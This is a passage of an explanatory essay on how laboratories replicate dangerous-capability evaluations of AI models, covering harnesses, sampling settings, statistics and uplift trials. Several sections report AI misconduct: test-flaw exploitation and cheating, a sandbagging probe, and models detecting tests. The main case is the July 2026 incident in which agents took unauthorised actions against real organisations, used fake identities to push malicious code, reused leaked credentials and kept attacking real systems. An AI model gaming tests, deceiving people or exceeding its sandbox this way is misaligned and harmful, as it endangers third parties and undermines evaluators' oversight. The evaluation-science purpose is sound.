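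- To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible set-up, with the tools and budget that a capable user would have.
- To show that one model outperforms another, they should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget, and the same set-up or a fixed group of set-ups.
- To show that safeguards work, they should use the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could carry out.

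If the laboratories don't agree on what to measure, one may use a standard set-up to compare several models fairly, while the other tunes its set-up to this model. Both scores would be correct, but they would measure different things, much as the SQuAD2.0 scores did. The likely sign of this is that the model scores higher on most of the tasks at the laboratory that spent longer on elicitation.

The playbook's other main contribution is a list of what evaluators should report, including the software that surrounds the model, which OpenAI calls the "harness". For example, GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's long hacking exercises when the harness condenses earlier work to keep the important parts available. A laboratory whose harness can't do this would get a lower score from the same model. OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If one attempt to repair a radio costs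 $10 and works 5% of the time, a repair costs $200 on average, which is a more informative measure of the threat than the 5% success rate alone.

OpenAI, which has an interest in how outsiders test its models, asks evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex, its own coding agent. This gives two laboratories a common starting point, but a weakness in Codex would lower both baselines.

To freeze the model, the laboratories need to fix its level of compression and the kind of system it runs on, as well as its name and version number. The company that hosts a model may run a compressed version, which needs less memory but may give slightly different answers. The laboratories can compare their files and agree on the level of compression if the model is open-weight, but for a closed model they need the developer's written confirmation that both are using the same version on the same kind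 of system. If the versions differ, their results will probably differ slightly across many tasks, with no obvious cause in the transcripts.

The tasks need freezing too, including any websites or downloads that the model will use. If a file that a task needs disappears from the internet between the two tests, the model may sometimes succeed at that task in the first laboratory and always fail in the second. When a laboratory finds a mistake in a task, it should tell the other, and both should make the same correction or drop the task.

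The laboratories should take their record of settings from the software's logs, because written summaries leave things out. The third exercise's report says that Model E did worse at high temperatures, while Model F was less sensitive. Seah and colleagues suggest that two other settings explain this. Sampling for Model F was limited to the 64 most likely tokens, and to the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability, while Model E had no such limits. A second laboratory that copied only the temperature could therefore get quite different results. UK AISI's web summary of the exercise swaps the two models, which is probably an error, since the full report supports its version with scores and settings.

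Some differences in settings hardly affect the score but are obvious elsewhere in the records. When the laboratories removed the models' tool for running Python programs, the models found other ways to run them, but token use on Intercode rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. If two laboratories get similar scores but very different token counts, they should check whether a tool is missing or broken in one of their set-ups.

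The record should also state how many attempts the model gets and how they are scored. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of repairing each of the 50 radios on any attempt, and gets ten attempts at each. If the score is the average over attempts, its expected score is 15 radios. If one success in ten is enough, its expected score is about 49, because the chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. This choice matters in practice, since about half of the Intercode tasks had both successes and failures over ten attempts.

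Different token limits are easier to correct for afterwards, as long as the logs show how many tokens each attempt used. Seah and colleagues estimated scores under smaller limits by counting only the successes that had used fewer tokens than the smaller limit. If one laboratory gives the model a million tokens per radio and another gives it ten million, the second can count only the repairs that took fewer than a million. This is only an approximation if the model is told its limit, because it may work differently with a larger one.

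### The calibration task and the separate runs

Before the real test, both laboratories run a cheap, harmless calibration task and look for differences in their results. The first exercise used maths problems. The model could solve nearly all of them, so a score of 89.9% suggested a problem with the set-up. This problem would have been harder to notice on a dangerous task that the model usually fails, because a low score would have seemed normal.

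A calibration task can also be too easy. A maths problem that needs only one short answer won't reveal a tool that stops responding after an hour or a harness that loses the record of earlier work. The laboratories should therefore include at least one long task that uses all the tools, such as finding a fault in a radio that takes many measurements to locate.

The laboratories can use the same stage to choose settings. UK AISI recommends trying several settings on a few representative tasks, because the best temperature, for example, may differ between models. These trial tasks should not count towards the final score. If a laboratory tries ten prompts on the scored tasks and keeps the best one, part of that prompt's advantage will be luck, and a second laboratory that uses it will probably get a lower score.

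After calibration, each laboratory should run the real test without seeing the other's results. If it knows the other's score, it may search for bugs only when the two scores differ and stop as soon as they match. Mistakes that happen to bring the scores together would then go uncorrected. An outsider might detect this bias if one laboratory made several late corrections that all moved its score towards the other's.

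In the first exercise, the teams met every week and fixed problems together. That suited a study of methods, but it makes the final agreement between Singapore and the US weak evidence that laboratories working separately would agree. The Network published Singapore's original 89.9% next to the corrected figure, so readers can see how far apart the teams had been. It also suggested that laboratories register their plans before testing. Each laboratory could also send its scores and transcripts to a third party before seeing the other's.

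The Network took a similar precaution with marking in its third exercise, where the organisers kept the AI judges' verdicts separate from the human markers' sheets because participants in the previous exercise had raised concerns about influence. Laboratories that use both AI and human graders should do the same.

### Reading the transcripts and comparing the results

Explaining why a model got a particular score requires the transcripts. In the third exercise, a keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment, such as missing files and timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, so the environment didn't cause every failure. But a laboratory with a more reliable environment might well have got higher scores.

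Laboratories also need to check successful runs for cheating. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a human about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. If one laboratory counts such successes and the other excludes them, their estimates could differ by a factor of two even when they use the same transcripts. They therefore need to agree on what counts as cheating before they start.

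It is harder to tell when a model changes its behaviour because it detects a test. Apollo Research looked for sandbagging in GPT-5.5 by suggesting to the model that high scores might block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, but that its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of suspecting an alignment test in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% of comparison samples. The correct answers are reassuring, but they can't show how the model would behave without that suspicion.

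A laboratory's computers can also reveal who is running the test. In one experiment, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment, and the agent worked out AISI's name and some of its recent research. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same specification and still give a model different clues about who is testing it. One way to look for such differences is to compare the model's written reasoning in both sets of transcripts.

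For the final comparison, the laboratories should go through the results task by task and grade some of each other's transcripts. If both give a transcript the same grade, their grading isn't the cause of the difference in results. If one team accepts a repair that the other rejects, the two should agree on a rule and apply it to all the transcripts from both laboratories.

The two laboratories can then exchange harnesses and repeat a few of the tasks on which their results differ most. Suppose the model usually succeeds on these tasks in laboratory A and usually fails in laboratory B. If it succeeds in B with A's harness, the difference probably came from the harness. If it still fails, the laboratories should check the model version, the hosting and the computers that ran the tasks. The published results should include both original scores, every correction and the reason for it, and a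 statistical test of whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce.

### What a shared task format carries over

Much of this work is easier if one laboratory can send its test to the other as files. METR designed its Task Standard for this purpose. Each task is a package of code that sets up the computer the model will work on, gives the instructions and scores the result. AISI's Inspect, which it released publicly in 2024, is a broader framework that also handles the prompts, the tools, the conversation with the model and grading by other models.

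For the radio test, such a package could contain the 50 simulated radios, the parts manual and the program that checks for the test signal. It would not standardize the model version, how a company hosts the model or how much effort each laboratory puts into elicitation, and it would not ensure that two human graders agree.

Some technical differences also remain. Companies' models represent messages and tool use differently, so for the third exercise AISI suggested code to translate these into Inspect's standard terms. On one Intercode task, both models failed all ten attempts. The analysts found that the task itself was fine, but an agent's computer had been unable to download an online file that they could open in an ordinary web browser.

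A common format can also spread mistakes. The instructions for another Intercode task gave the model the wrong name for the file it was meant to use, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found that this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Laboratories that use the same package can all lose attempts this way, and their scores will still agree. Reading the transcripts is the best way to find such shared errors.

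Changing the software used to run a test can affect scores. When METR added tasks and moved from its older software, Vivaria, to Inspect, it announced the change and retested models on the new setup. A replicator who has to use different software from the first laboratory should similarly run at least one older model on both systems. If the older model's score changes, the replicator can't attribute a similar change in the new model's score to the model itself.

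### Repeating a dangerous test repeats its danger

Repeating a hacking test can harm real people because the model being tested may act outside the simulation, whereas recalculating how far sulfur dioxide would travel can't release any gas.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident that occurred between July 25 and 28, 2026, while the institute was testing seven models in two simulated networks. The institute had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

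In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade its maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests within an hour. AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

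AISI had not told the models to deceive anyone, but it also had not told them to avoid using the internet in this way. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Such a mistake would normally just produce a low score, but here it may have encouraged the model to look for a solution on the real internet. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because models also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.

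The runs also affected one another, because one agent left messages and login details on a public website, where later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had left there. Two laboratories that test models with open internet access could interfere with each other in the same way, even if their staff never share results.

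A configuration mistake at one outside tester, the security company Irregular, affected the tests of two developers. Irregular meant to keep its hacking exercises offline and told the models they had no internet access, but the mistake left the exercises connected. In one test of OpenAI's models, the target's invented name happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation from Irregular's test environment. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth such incident.

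An evaluator can't rely on the model to notice that a test has reached real systems and stop. In Anthropic's three original cases, Opus 4.7 recognised this and kept attacking. Mythos 5 realised that it was on the real internet but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. Only a newer research model stopped on its own, and it still went further than Anthropic would have wanted.

More attempts make the score more precise but also increase the danger. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unauthorised actions. If each run independently carried that risk, a second laboratory running the same test ten times would have about a 90% chance of at least one such incident. The true figure is uncertain, because most of the actions came from one sustained line of activity and some agents built on what others had left behind. Still, the estimate suggests that laboratories should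 decide how many attempts they need and run no more than that.

After the incident, UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On October 1, 2026, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed the design of its tests and test environments. It had completed this first phase with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most of its testing that week.

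A specification for a dangerous test should include safety conditions. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it and its outside testers agree on scope, internet access, password handling, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and incident reporting. Two laboratories repeating a test need common rules on all of these. Each also needs to confirm for itself that its environment is isolated, because otherwise the second laboratory may copy a mistake in the first's set-up along with the tasks.

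Sometimes the second laboratory can learn enough without running the dangerous part of the test. It can regrade the first laboratory's transcripts, which would reveal cheating and grading mistakes, though not whether better elicitation would raise the score. It can also run the test in a simulation. In September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Using simulations let AISI study the kind of behaviour seen in July without exposing real projects to it.

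Safer conditions make the comparison harder. If the first laboratory tested a model with open internet access and the second allows only a few approved downloads, the second may get a lower score because the model has fewer tools. AISI's new controls also make its results harder to compare with its earlier ones. Rerunning an older, less capable model under the new restrictions, as METR did when it changed software, would show how much they affect that model's score. A stronger model might lose more from the same restrictions, though.

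## Deciding whether two results agree

Two laboratories' scores will usually differ even after both have corrected their mistakes, so someone has to decide whether the second result confirms the first. The laboratories should define agreement before either has a score. Otherwise, a team that hopes for confirmation can choose a definition that its results already meet.

### Same number, same ranking or same decision

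Two results agree numerically if they differ by less than a stated amount. They agree in ranking if they put the same models or accidents in the same order. They can also lead to the same decision by falling on the same side of a threshold. The estimates in the ammonia analyses differed by factors of thousands, but most of the teams ranked the accidents similarly, and every team's estimate put the plant over the Dutch limit.

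The right definition of agreement depends on how people will use the result. A developer deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards cares most about whether both scores fall on the same side of the threshold. This definition is crude on its own, because with a threshold of 40%, scores of 39% and 41% count as disagreeing while 41% and 95% count as agreeing. An institute that has time to examine only one of five models needs the ranking, and an analyst who puts the success rate into a larger risk calculation needs the number itself.

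Rankings change with the tasks and the set-up, as scores do, even though they can seem more robust. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by the Israeli firm A Security, in which models looked for security holes that the firm had planted in web applications. Two open-weight Chinese models matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, although government tests have found open-weight models several months behind in hacking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the holes in each run, while GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. Each application had 14 holes, so DeepSeek's lead was about one hole per application. All the models worked inside the firm's own system of four agents, which may have suited some better than others.

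### A gap of 12 points

Suppose the radio test now draws on a pool of several thousand simulated radios, and the developer's capability threshold is 40%. Two laboratories follow the same specification, and each draws 100 radios at random. The model repairs 30 in the first laboratory and 42 in the second.

The standard error of the 12-point gap is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 100), or about 6.7 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about −1 to 25 points. The interval includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance. One laboratory may have drawn easier radios, or the model may have succeeded more often by luck. Yet the first laboratory reports that the model is below the threshold, and the second reports that it is above.

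The second report is weaker than it sounds. The first laboratory's 95% interval, 21% to 39%, is just below the threshold, but the second's, 32% to 52%, includes it. Because both laboratories used the same specification, they can also combine their results. Across both tests, the model repaired 72 of 200 radios, or 36%, with an interval of 29% to 43%. The fairest conclusion is that the tests were too small for a score so close to the threshold. Each laboratory would need about 250 radios to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12 points.

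If both laboratories test the same 100 radios, neither can have drawn easier ones, and the analysis has to compare the results radio by radio. The radios that both laboratories repaired, or that neither did, contain no information about which laboratory got more from the model. If the first laboratory alone repaired b radios and the second alone repaired c, the standard error of the gap is √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n, where n is the number of radios. The same totals of 30 and 42 can then support quite different conclusions:

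| | Mostly the same radios | Mostly different radios |
|---|---|---|
| Both repaired | 28 | 15 |
| Only the first laboratory repaired | 2 | 15 |
| Only the second laboratory repaired | 14 | 27 |
| Neither repaired | 56 | 43 |
| 95% interval for the gap, in points | 4.5 to 19.5 | −0.5 to 24.5 |

In the left-hand column, the second laboratory repaired nearly all the radios that the first did, and 12 more in total. Chance would rarely produce such a one-sided result, so the set-ups probably differ in some way, and the 14 radios that only the second laboratory repaired are the place to look for the difference. In the right-hand column, each laboratory repaired many radios that the other did not, and the interval is almost as wide as with separate draws.

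In either design, the analysis has to account for repeated attempts at the same radio. If each laboratory gives the model ten attempts at each of 100 radios, each laboratory has 1,000 results but only 100 radios. If the model always repairs some radios and never repairs the others, the extra 900 attempts add nothing to what the laboratory knows about the rest of the pool, and treating the results as if they came from 1,000 separate radios would make the interval about three times too narrow.

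### How much laboratories ordinarily differ

So far, the calculation with separate draws has assumed that two laboratories with the same specification differ only by chance. Laboratories that test chemicals and materials found out long ago that this is wrong, and they have an international standard for dealing with it, ISO 5725. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Accuracy (Trueness and Precision) of Measurement Methods and Results* (2003) reprints the 1994 text, which treats each result as the sum of three parts:

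y = m + B + e

Here m is the general average for the thing that the laboratories are measuring, B is the amount by which one laboratory tends to be high or low, and e is the random error in a single measurement. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, then has two parts:

total variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance

Suppose repeated runs of the radio test in one laboratory have a standard deviation of 4 points, and systematic differences between laboratories have a standard deviation of 6. Single runs from different laboratories then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 6²), or about 7.2 points. Under the standard, the limit for the difference between two results is 2.8 times the relevant standard deviation, where 2.8 is 1.96 × √2 rounded up. Two runs in one laboratory should therefore differ by less than about 11 points 95% of the time, and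 single runs in two laboratories by less than about 20. A 12-point gap would be suspicious if both runs came from one laboratory, but ordinary if they came from two.

Averaging more runs lowers the limit only slightly, because it reduces the random error but not B. If each laboratory averages ten runs, the limit falls from 20 points to 17, and even with unlimited runs it would stay just under 17. To lower it further, the laboratories have to find out why their results differ. The Bureau of Indian Standards text notes that large differences between laboratories may mean that the written method is not yet detailed enough. If two results differ by more than the limit, the standard treats both as suspect. This rule is useful for replicators, who tend to assume that the newcomer made the mistake.

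The standard is hard to use for AI models mainly because nobody knows how much results vary between laboratories. According to the standard, its 95% figure may be well off if fewer than 30 laboratories took part in the study that measured this variation. Only three laboratories ran the hacking tests in the Network's third exercise. If three laboratories' average scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, the true standard deviation across laboratories in general could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 points.

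ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* says that the participating laboratories should not all be specialists or have helped to develop the method, because experts agree more closely than ordinary users do. So far, the laboratories in joint AI exercises have mostly been such experts. The standard's current edition also assumes that every laboratory measures the identical item in the same way, but the developer of a closed model can prevent this by updating the model between tests.

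### Why "no significant difference" does not confirm a result

Suppose the two laboratories test only ten radios each, and the model repairs three in one laboratory and six in the other. The gap is 30 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −12 to 72, so the difference is not statistically significant. A laboratory could hide almost any disagreement this way by running a smaller test.

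To show that two results agree, the laboratories need an equivalence test. They state a margin, the largest difference they would accept as agreement, and then calculate a 90% interval for the gap between the results. They conclude that the results agree only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two tests, one for each end of the margin, each with a 5% chance of error. This method reverses the burden of proof, so a small sample makes agreement harder to claim.

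The table applies a margin of 10 points either way to some invented results.

| Scores | Radios per laboratory | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 10 | −12 to 72 | −5 to 65 | Unclear |
| 30% and 42% | 100 | −1 to 25 | 1 to 23 | Unclear |
| 36% and 38% | 400 | −5 to 9 | −4 to 8 | They agree |
| 36% and 39% | 4,000 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | They agree, although there is a small real difference |
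| 30% and 50% | 400 | 13 to 27 | 14 to 26 | They disagree |

Showing agreement takes a large sample. Even if the model's success rate is exactly 36% in both laboratories, each would need about 400 radios for an 80% chance of passing this test.

The margin should be the largest difference that would leave the safeguards unchanged. Near the threshold, this may be only a percentage point or two, and no practical test could show such close agreement. The laboratories would then do better to test whether the model is below the threshold, and to conclude that it is only if the top of the interval is below the threshold. With a score of 35% and a threshold of 40%, this takes about 350 radios.

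Passing an equivalence test shows that two laboratories get similar scores, but a third might still get a different score, and the first two might have made the same error.

### When the higher score should count

Under ISO 5725, a laboratory whose two results are close enough reports their average. This works for a chemical sample because errors in both directions tend to cancel. But a capability score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If the second laboratory got 42% rather than 30% because it wrote better prompts, the average of 36% describes neither set-up, and adding a third laboratory with poor prompts would lower it further. There is therefore a good argument for comparing the higher valid score with the threshold.

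Zero Energy is AISI's most difficult simulated network. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations, and its designers did not deliberately leave any route open. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models broke through the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Ten failures with GPT-6.2 Astra at another laboratory would not invalidate AISI's successes. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI described even its own results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

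The best laboratory may be better at elicitation than any plausible attacker, which is a reason to define the attacker's skill and budget in the specification and exclude scores that required more of either. Averaging the scores of five laboratories wouldn't solve this problem, because the average doesn't correspond to any particular attacker either.

Chance is a more serious problem. Suppose the model's true success rate is 35%, and five equally skilled laboratories each test it on 100 radios. The highest of the five scores will be about 40.5% on average, and the chance that at least one laboratory reports 40% or more is about 60%. A developer that invited more evaluators would be more likely to cross the threshold, even with no change in the model. Repeating the highest-scoring laboratory's set-up on new radios and counting the new score instead corrects for this. The new score will probably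 fall back towards 35% if the first was luck, but it should stay high if the first came from better elicitation.

This inflation affects success rates more than it affects demonstrations. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps, too many to complete by accident, so a single genuine success shows that the model can do it. Its success rate remains very uncertain. If the true rate is 10%, a second laboratory that also makes ten attempts has a 35% chance of seeing no successes, so a result of zero would hardly contradict the first.

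Cheating or leaked answers can make a high score invalid. METR, for example, halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 after excluding successes that exploited flaws in the tests. Leaks are harder to establish. The Chinese developer Z.ai said that its open-weight model GLM-5.2 was roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had written and kept private. Leaked answers could explain why a model does better on public tests, but GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8, by 75% to 87%, on a public coding test that CAISI ran. The developer's choice of tests or settings may therefore explain more of the disagreement.

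Low scores need as much scrutiny as high ones. CAISI notes that its results on that public test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, software and token budget. On school mathematics competitions, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. If laboratories check only surprisingly high scores for errors, they will discard false successes but keep false failures, and their estimates will be too low.

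### Uplift trials in biology

The rules above are hardest to apply to uplift trials, because people vary more than simulated radios do and testing each participant can take weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory work in biology. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and 76 to have access to only the internet. The developers' separate safety filters were off.

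Hong and colleagues registered in advance that their main outcome would be whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

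The trial can't support the claim that "AI doesn't help novices", though news reports could easily present it that way. If a government had said beforehand that anything less than a doubling of the success rate was acceptable, the trial would have failed to show that the uplift was acceptably small, because the interval extends past a doubling. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%.

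The interval's width also makes the trial hard to contradict. Suppose that in a second trial of the same size, 12 people succeed with AI and 5 succeed without it. The ratio would be about 2.4, and journalists would report that AI more than doubles a novice's chances. Yet the difference between the two trials' results would not be statistically significant.

Other outcomes in the same trial look more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4,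 with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The outcomes are compatible, since AI could well help people get further without helping many of them finish. But a second team that measured how far people got, and found a clear benefit, would appear to contradict Hong's main result while agreeing with Hong's other results. A replication therefore has to use the same main outcome. It should also treat the combined estimate as a hypothesis to test, since the researchers chose that analysis only after the trial.

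According to Hong and colleagues, the best-known studies of 2024, by Mouton and colleagues at RAND and Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, had people plan procedures and find information entirely in text. Those earlier studies measured whether AI helps someone produce a better plan or answer, while Hong's trial measured whether it helps them carry out the work. The two kinds of study can give different results, because planning doesn't test whether someone can handle delicate samples. In Hong's trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

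Developers have also run hands-on trials, including one by Anthropic in 2025. Hong and colleagues describe the earlier hands-on studies as pilots with ten people or fewer, short tasks, or both. If three of five people in such a small trial succeeded with AI and two of five without it, the ratio of success rates would be 1.5, with an interval from about 0.4 to 5.5, which is compatible with Hong's result and almost any other.

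None of these studies replicates another. They use different tasks, outcomes and models, so the text studies and the laboratory trial wouldn't confirm each other if both found little uplift, or refute each other if their findings differed. They are more useful as evidence for separate steps in an argument. A model that doesn't improve people's plans probably won't help them much in the laboratory, but a model that does improve their plans may still not help them there.

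Repeating Hong's trial exactly may already be impossible, since developers retire old models. A trial with current models would be more useful for decisions, but if it found a large uplift, nobody could tell whether the models had improved or the first trial had missed an effect. Adding a group that used one of the 2025 models would help distinguish these explanations, if a developer still offered one. It is also getting harder to keep the comparison group free of AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on the participants' laptops and network, but four people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI to help them study.

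The rule that the higher score counts also needs adjusting for uplift trials. An uplift estimate is the difference between two groups' averages, so it can be too high if the AI group happens to have better participants or the other group worse ones. Picking the highest estimate from several small trials would mostly select for luck, so evaluators should instead combine trials that test the same question. The combined figure is still a kind of lower bound, because it depends on how well participants elicit the AI's capabilities. Hong's participants had four hours of training in using AI and often failed to get correct answers from it on one of the harder tasks, so people with better training might have gained more.

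### Two institutes and the open-weight gap

The best public example of two bodies measuring the same capability on the same model comes from estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. This gap matters because defenders can use it to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same skills and no effective safeguards.

In July 2026, both institutes published assessments of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 narrow hacking exercises and found that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI used public benchmarks, including one in which models attack known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and also found it similar to Opus 4.6.

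This is fairly good evidence, because the tasks were different. CAISI also hosted the model on its own servers and checked its set-up by reproducing the developer's published scores on two other tests. But the institutes aren't fully independent. CAISI ran its tests with Inspect, AISI's software, and the two published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month.

The agreement is also less precise than it looks. Each institute measured the gap by finding the older closed model that GLM-5.2 most resembled. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so if these are the nearest matches, the measured gap can only be about seven months or about four. Two institutes could agree exactly because so few answers are possible. Neither said beforehand how close two models' scores had to be to count as similar.

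Both results came from AISI. On its simulated networks, which require a long series of steps, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, so AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months. AISI gives this result less weight because it used fewer simulations, and it doesn't know whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

The two institutes' figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro are hard to compare because they cover different subjects. AISI found the model about five months behind on its narrow hacking exercises, while CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind across five subjects, including hacking, mathematics, software and natural science. CAISI combines the subjects with a method from educational testing, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on θ − δ. This gives a single ranking, but it assumes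 that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. A model that is relatively good at hacking and relatively weak at abstract puzzles would get a middling ability score, and its overall gap would be a poor measure of how far behind it is at hacking.

DeepSeek's own figures make V4 Pro look better still, putting it level with models that were only about two months old. CAISI chose its tests, some of them private, before it saw the results. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on a science test, but the two disagreed about the model's standing, mainly because they had selected different tests. Re-running DeepSeek's tests would have confirmed its figures without revealing this disagreement.

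Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking skill from the research group Epoch AI and found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI put the average gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at four months on its general index.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Gap in months |
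|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking exercises | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | About 4, from the release dates |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow hacking exercises | 5 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General index | 4 on average |

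Only the first and third rows come close to a replication, since they cover the same model and similar skills but with different tasks and testers. Barry's estimate is for a later model, so the gap itself may have changed. The two general figures, four months and eight, may conflict, but one is an average over the leading open-weight models and the other is for a single model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an earlier estimate of four to eight months for the general gap, but took it from external data, so it is not a separate measurement.

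A smaller comparison shows how two results can agree by one definition but not by another. On the benchmark based on Chrome's software, CAISI first gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, plus or minus 0.9. Two weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI gave it 24% on the same benchmark, without explaining the change. If 0.9 is the standard error and the second score is about as precise, the difference is about as large as chance would plausibly produce, so the scores may not agree. The ranking is the same either way, because both scores are well below Kimi K3's 32% and Claude Mythos Preview's 57%, so the difference doesn't matter to a defender deciding which of these models to worry about.

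The rule that the higher score counts can't determine the size of the gap between open-weight and closed models, because both scores are lower bounds. The gap would shrink with better elicitation of the open-weight model and widen with better elicitation of the closed models. AISI says its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. Defenders lose more by preparing too late than too early, so they should plan for the short end of the range, about four months.

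## Tracing the cause of a disagreement: earthquake hazard and smoke from nuclear war

When two results differ by more than chance allows, someone has to find the cause, and the size of the gap does little to reveal it. In the 1980s, two studies of earthquake hazard at American nuclear plants gave average estimates that differed by a factor of 100 or more at some sites, and nobody has fully explained the difference. In a later dispute over whether smoke from a small nuclear war would cool the whole planet, scientists have traced much of the disagreement to a few assumptions about what burns and how high the smoke rises.

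### How to trace a gap

The teams should first check whether they answered the same question, since an ambiguous scenario caused much of the disagreement in the ammonia study. If each result combines the views of several experts, the teams should compare medians as well as means, because one extreme opinion can move a mean a long way without changing the median. They should then compare intermediate quantities, working from the inputs towards the answer, until they find the step where their results start to differ. Finally, each team should repeat its calculation with a single input replaced by the other team's value, and do this for each input in turn.

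Swapping can explain why the two teams in the sulfur dioxide example got different distances, 4.5 miles and 17 miles. If the first team changes only the constants, its distance rises to 11.3 miles, a factor of 2.5. Adding the second tank raises it to 16.6 miles, a further factor of 1.5, so the constants mattered more.

The two factors multiply to give the whole gap because the formula has no thresholds. Many calculations have them, and swapping inputs from one side only can then mislead. Suppose the model in the radio test repairs 12 radios in a laboratory that gives it a small token budget and a manual it can't search. It repairs 14 if the manual is made searchable, because it runs out of tokens, and 14 if only the budget is raised, because it still can't search the manual. With both changes it repairs 33. This laboratory would conclude from single swaps that neither input matters much,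 while a laboratory that started with both would find that removing either one cuts the score by more than half. Teams should therefore swap from both sides and try the most important inputs together.

### Two studies of the same reactors

An earthquake hazard estimate gives the yearly chance that shaking at a site will exceed a certain strength. It combines a source model and a ground-motion model. The source model covers where earthquakes start, how often they occur and how large they are. The ground-motion model covers how strongly the ground shakes at a given distance from an earthquake. East of the Rocky Mountains, large earthquakes are so rare that scientists don't understand their causes well, and competent experts interpret the limited evidence very differently.

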